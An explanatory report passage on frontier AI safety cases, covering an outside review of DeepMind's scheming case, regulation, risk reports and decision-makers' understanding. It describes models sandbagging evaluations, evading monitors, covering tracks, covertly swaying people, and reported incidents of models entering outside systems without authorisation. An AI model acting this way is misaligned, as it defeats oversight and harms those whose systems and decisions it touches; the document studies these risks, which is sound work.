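But DeepMind's reasoning concerns people who want to cause harm, and CrowdStrike's bad update was an accident. A saboteur has to find a change that is both harmful and likely to pass review, and every failed attempt may give the saboteur away, whereas an honest engineer whose mistake is caught can just fix it. Companies also release enormous numbers of updates without disaster, so one bad update is weak evidence of a saboteur's chances.

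Accidents still matter to the argument because they show how much damage one approved change can do. A saboteur who could pass off such a change as a mistake might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed. An AI that writes a large share of a company's code would also have many more opportunities to make one than any single employee.

Cases of deliberate wrongdoing by insiders would be better evidence. The reviewers briefly mention one, in which a trader's unauthorised bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €4.9 billion in 2008. It shows that an insider can cause severe harm despite oversight. But the trader worked hard to hide his positions, which fits DeepMind's view that stealth matters. The case does not show how much skill he needed.

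How much the accidents weaken the safety case therefore depends on which claim DeepMind was making. Its top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This doesn't mention scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately. The CrowdStrike outage is a strong objection to the broad claim, since a misaligned AI could also cause harm without hiding anything. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim about scheming. However, DeepMind gave hardly any evidence for the stealth premise behind that narrower claim, and providing such evidence is the developer's job.

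### Weighing the test results

Two of the reviewers also tried formally weighing the evidence, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts for situational awareness.

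Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests essentially checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get past an automated monitor. A third stealth test counted slightly against the safety case, because models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

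The reviewers did not publish numerical scores for the weight of evidence, because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective and the tests too interdependent. The two who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to look at it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful". The team also did not calculate confidence in the top-level claim, because the argument was not yet logically sound and still had unresolved defeaters.

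### Three counter-cases

The reviewers then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case had not justified its conclusion. The first concerns the tests. Its most serious point is that a model with enough situational awareness to recognise a test might fail the awareness tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and could then score the same as a model that has no such awareness. DeepMind acknowledged the problem but offered no way to tell the two apart.

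The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work or who could stop it. It listed several reasons why oversight might work less well on AI than on employees, including the speed of AI systems and the volume of code they produce, but did not resolve them. The reviewers added that a model's surroundings can make up for abilities it lacks. A prompt may contain facts that the model would otherwise have to discover, and a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one without any single step raising an alarm.

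In the third, the reviewers argued that tests of a model cannot justify releasing it unless the organisation around it is also sound. The developer may update the model after the tests, or commercial pressure may weaken the controls. Other safety-critical industries require evidence about organisational processes as well as the product.

The reviewers' standards were demanding. They judged the case as if it supported a release decision, although they were unsure that it did. To counter the developer's bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. They also asked for proof that the model was not sandbagging, which perhaps no developer could yet supply. They acknowledged that the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not specific to DeepMind.

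It is also hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The team noticed many of the problems on a first, unstructured reading, although they had studied the method the week before. No second team reviewed the case without the method, and Bloomfield, one of the authors, co-invented it.

The work was slow compared with the pace of AI development. DeepMind had extended its conclusion only to immediate successors of the tested models within four months. One round of review took three months, and the review was published in April 2026, long after the four-month period had ended.

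## Safety cases as a regulatory requirement

An offshore operator in Britain cannot legally run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted its safety case. No regulator had a similar power over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could only publish their objections. As of December 2026, the main European and American rules for frontier AI still do not require developers to have a safety case accepted before they release a model.

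### What developers have to produce

| Rule | Legal force | What the developer produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | A report on each model before release | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | The state attorney general, who can sue over violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with effect from January 2027 | Published safety protocols and incident reports | A state oversight office and the attorney general |
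| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an external audit | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |

None of the four sets a level of confidence that a developer must reach.

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have less paperwork than those that prove compliance in some other way. Before placing a model on the market, signatories must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on the risks they identified, their analysis and their mitigations, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. They must also explain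 why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, as a safety case does, but they choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sounds much stricter in one place, where it says that developers will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. No confidence calculation could meet that standard if it were taken literally. However, the standard only determines when a developer may use a less advanced method, not whether it may release the model. The chapter also covers models rather than the AI systems that companies build from them, whereas a safety case is about a system in a particular setting.

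The two state laws are mainly about disclosure. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its framework or for making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not approve releases. New York's law is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. One document can address several of these rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, though METR warns that it may not fully comply.

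Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone else. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text allows that governments may eventually make these measures law.

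On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditor also doesn't check everything a safety case argues, so it could find every control working as designed on a model that needs much stronger controls.

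### The argument for requiring safety cases

Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could be useful both to companies regulating themselves and to governments. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), added that writing and reviewing safety cases would help developers keep safety commitments they had already made.

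Requiring a safety case is attractive mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of evidence counts against release. If the regulator instead had to show that a model was dangerous, it would usually fail when evidence was sparse, and the release would go ahead. Safety cases are also flexible. They come from a style of regulation in which the law sets a goal and the operator argues that it has met that goal. This suits frontier AI, where a specific test written into law could be obsolete within months.

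But flexibility leaves open how much work is enough. In aviation, DO-178C addresses this by grading software according to what would happen if it failed. Level A software could cause a catastrophe and must meet 71 objectives, including tests showing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. Level D software could cause only minor problems and must meet 26, while level E software has no effect on safety and must meet none. For cars, ISO 26262 grades hazards by how severe they are, how often drivers are exposed to them and how easily drivers could control them.

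Barrett and colleagues call an argument based on such a standard "indirect". The developer shows that it followed the standard, and the standard specifies what probability of failure the developer can then claim. They found no equivalent standard for frontier AI in early 2025, and neither the EU code nor the accord has provided one since. The EU code does not specify which checks each level of risk requires, and the standards due in January are internal standards for the companies' controls.

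An equivalent for general-purpose AI models would be hard to write. Engineers can work out what a software failure would do to an aircraft because the software has a fixed function. A general-purpose model has many uses, and the worst outcome may depend on an ability that nobody has tested.

Barrett and colleagues proposed the more modest step of writing guidelines on how to assess confidence, which regulations could then require developers to follow. This seems more workable than setting a minimum confidence level in law. They thought even 95% confidence could be far too low for a high-risk system, yet reaching 95% overall in their small example required 99.3% confidence in every part. A legal minimum would also give developers a strong incentive to make generous estimates, and a regulator would struggle to prove any of them wrong.

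Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic aim is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them. This requires regulators who can follow the argument. The paper cites a workshop at which British regulators consistently said they had too few technical experts, and a finding that less than 1% of new American AI PhDs go into government.

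### Paper safety

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that it had missed the key dangers. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety" in which the military outsourced the work, assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and audited only the process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

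Nimrod is evidence for both sides of the debate. Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared its safety case with proper skill and care. A law that makes a company produce a safety case cannot easily make it look for evidence that its system is unsafe.

*Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) describes railway signalling projects in which safety management has come to mean little more than delivering safety cases. In these projects, any change to the approved design invalidates the safety case until assessors repeat their assessment. Frontier developers change their models and the surrounding software far more often than railways change their signals, so applying the same rule strictly would either stop routine updates or encourage developers to classify most changes as too small to require reassessment. Barrett and colleagues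 suggested research on using monitoring after release to update confidence, which might avoid some of the repeated work.

Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and were cautious about extending them to healthcare. They argued that hospitals might get more from using safety cases to set out their risks than from using them to prove to a regulator that risks were acceptable.

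### Risk reports as an alternative

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar proposal for AI companies in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A risk report would gather all the significant evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews and risks the company cannot rule out. It would not have to reach a conclusion about how high the risk is.

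Greenblatt's main worry is that researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. He expects the pressure to reach that conclusion to be worse because a company that failed to make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway. The people writing a risk report can face pressure too, but their job is at least to present the strongest evidence on both sides.

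Greenblatt considers the objection that this relieves developers of the burden of proof. Companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it, and a report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to proceed. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that "this safety case was poorly done" would ever persuade anyone to take strong action, and expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones. He would still have developers say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They might also include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

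The disagreement therefore depends on what happens when a safety case fails. If a regulator can block the release, a poor safety case has consequences whether or not it alarms the public, and much of Greenblatt's objection no longer applies. One reader replied to him with roughly this point. Under the rules in force in December 2026, no regulator decides on release by accepting or rejecting a safety case, so his assumption that companies would carry on despite a failed one is reasonable. Even a regulator that could refuse release would depend on evidence that the developer had chosen to collect, and a risk report would help with that problem.

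Greenblatt also proposes that outside experts with no financial ties to the company review the report, request more information and say publicly whether the company's redactions hid important evidence. He suggests that reviewers might promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. The accord's published outline calls for the auditor to be independent but has no other comparable safeguard, and the company being audited hires the auditor.

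In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work or otherwise act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall judgement, but questioned parts of the reasoning. Because Anthropic used the report to argue for a conclusion about the level of risk, the pilot shows that a risk report can contain much of what goes into a safety case. The outside review is arguably the more important feature, and both risk reports and safety cases can have one.

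### A safety case only at release

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York support safety cases but think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), they point out that proposals for AI safety cases rely on the success of safety cases in other industries as support. That success doesn't support the AI versions if they leave out the practices behind it.

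Feakins et al. think the most important omission is everything that happens before release. Engineers in established industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made over years, and bird-strike testing is one step among many. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins et al. would also want evidence such as how the developer changed its training methods to limit dangerous capabilities, or whether managers considered the risks of a new architecture before building it.

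They criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a sound organisation matters even more when a model is more capable and less understood. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case reached much the same view.

They also object to a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases exist to let each operator argue from its own circumstances. This objection applies to Barrett and colleagues' suggestion that regulators or industry might standardise some argument templates. It applies less to their guidelines on assessing confidence, which would govern how people judge an argument but leave its content open.

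The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but an AI developer often cannot predict which abilities a training run will produce. AI safety cases will therefore have to rely more on testing the finished model than aviation safety cases do. This unpredictability is also a reason to collect more evidence during development, because a developer who tests only at the end may discover a dangerous ability after the model has had opportunities to use it.

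### Can leading models still be called unable?

In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents, as Mascellino recounts. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A safety case that covered only customer use would not have applied to any of these tests.

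The incidents also undermine the cyber inability argument. A model that can break into a real organisation's systems during a test could do much of the same work for someone with little skill, which is the uplift that the template's first subclaim rules out. The subclaim is therefore no longer credible for models with this ability, even if the systems they entered had weak defences, because real attackers look for weak defences too.

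The subclaim about novel attacks is also in doubt. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The White House had given a similar assessment two days earlier. Still, a model that can help find an unknown weakness in cryptography could plausibly help someone invent a new kind of attack.

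Developers can still use inability arguments for weaker models and for other harms. For leading models and cyberattacks, they will need one of the alternatives that Barrett and colleagues mention. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm but claims that safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts the same risk but claims that the system can be relied on not to cause harm. The 2026 incidents count against both, because the barrier between the test and the internet failed and the models did not stop when they had reason to think the targets were real. A control argument also has to cover people, monitoring and access permissions, so it will usually have more parts in which confidence could be too low.

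### What the decision-maker understands

An executive or official who must approve a release may have little technical training or time. Barrett and colleagues recommend a one-page chart with ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. The confidence rating in their example is low, which they expected to prompt questions. The decision-maker should also see definitions of the system and of "unacceptable risk", with thresholds in money or lives.

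They advise describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm, because "90% safe" may encourage people to take it. They also want developers to test the chart on its intended readers in randomised trials and to keep its designers out of the evaluation.

Under Assurance 2.0, the chart would do little to distinguish one finished safety case from another. Barrett and colleagues say that once a case is indefeasible, the evidence is robust, the argument is sound and scientific agreement exists. The first three ratings should therefore be high for any finished case, and only the calculated confidence, which is the figure they trust least, would differ. The chart would be more informative for an unfinished case, where it could show an executive which part still needs work.

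Bloomfield and Rushby's method also includes a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator declares that they understand the system, have explored the doubts and know what evidence would disprove the claim. An evaluator could sign this statement without it being true, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, look for a way to check it. They argue that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. That is less certain now that companies are in a hurry and an AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

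Their August 2026 proposal has two parts. The first is a written account of why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It must show that the argument is consistent, based on evidence and in agreement with outside sources. It must also identify the argument's simplifications and explain why they are close enough to the truth. For instance, the assumption that human reviewers read every line of an AI's code might be harmless in a small project but dangerously false in a large one.

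The second part is a personal statement by the decision-maker, set out as a small safety case. Its top-level claim is that they understand enough to make this decision. The evidence comes from tests of whether they can explain the matter, reason about it, predict what would happen, challenge the argument and revise their view. The tests cover the decision, its framing, the system in its setting and the safety argument. The decision-maker must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

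Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied the proposal to RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. The company wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products, and the risk is that the agent schemes. After examining what RobotCorp's managers would need to understand, the researchers changed the system and the safety argument as well as the decision. They also found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers do not currently give customers.

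The researchers devised tests for the managers but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether people who pass would make better decisions about releasing AI. An executive could presumably be coached to pass the tests, just as a company can be coached to produce a good-looking safety case.
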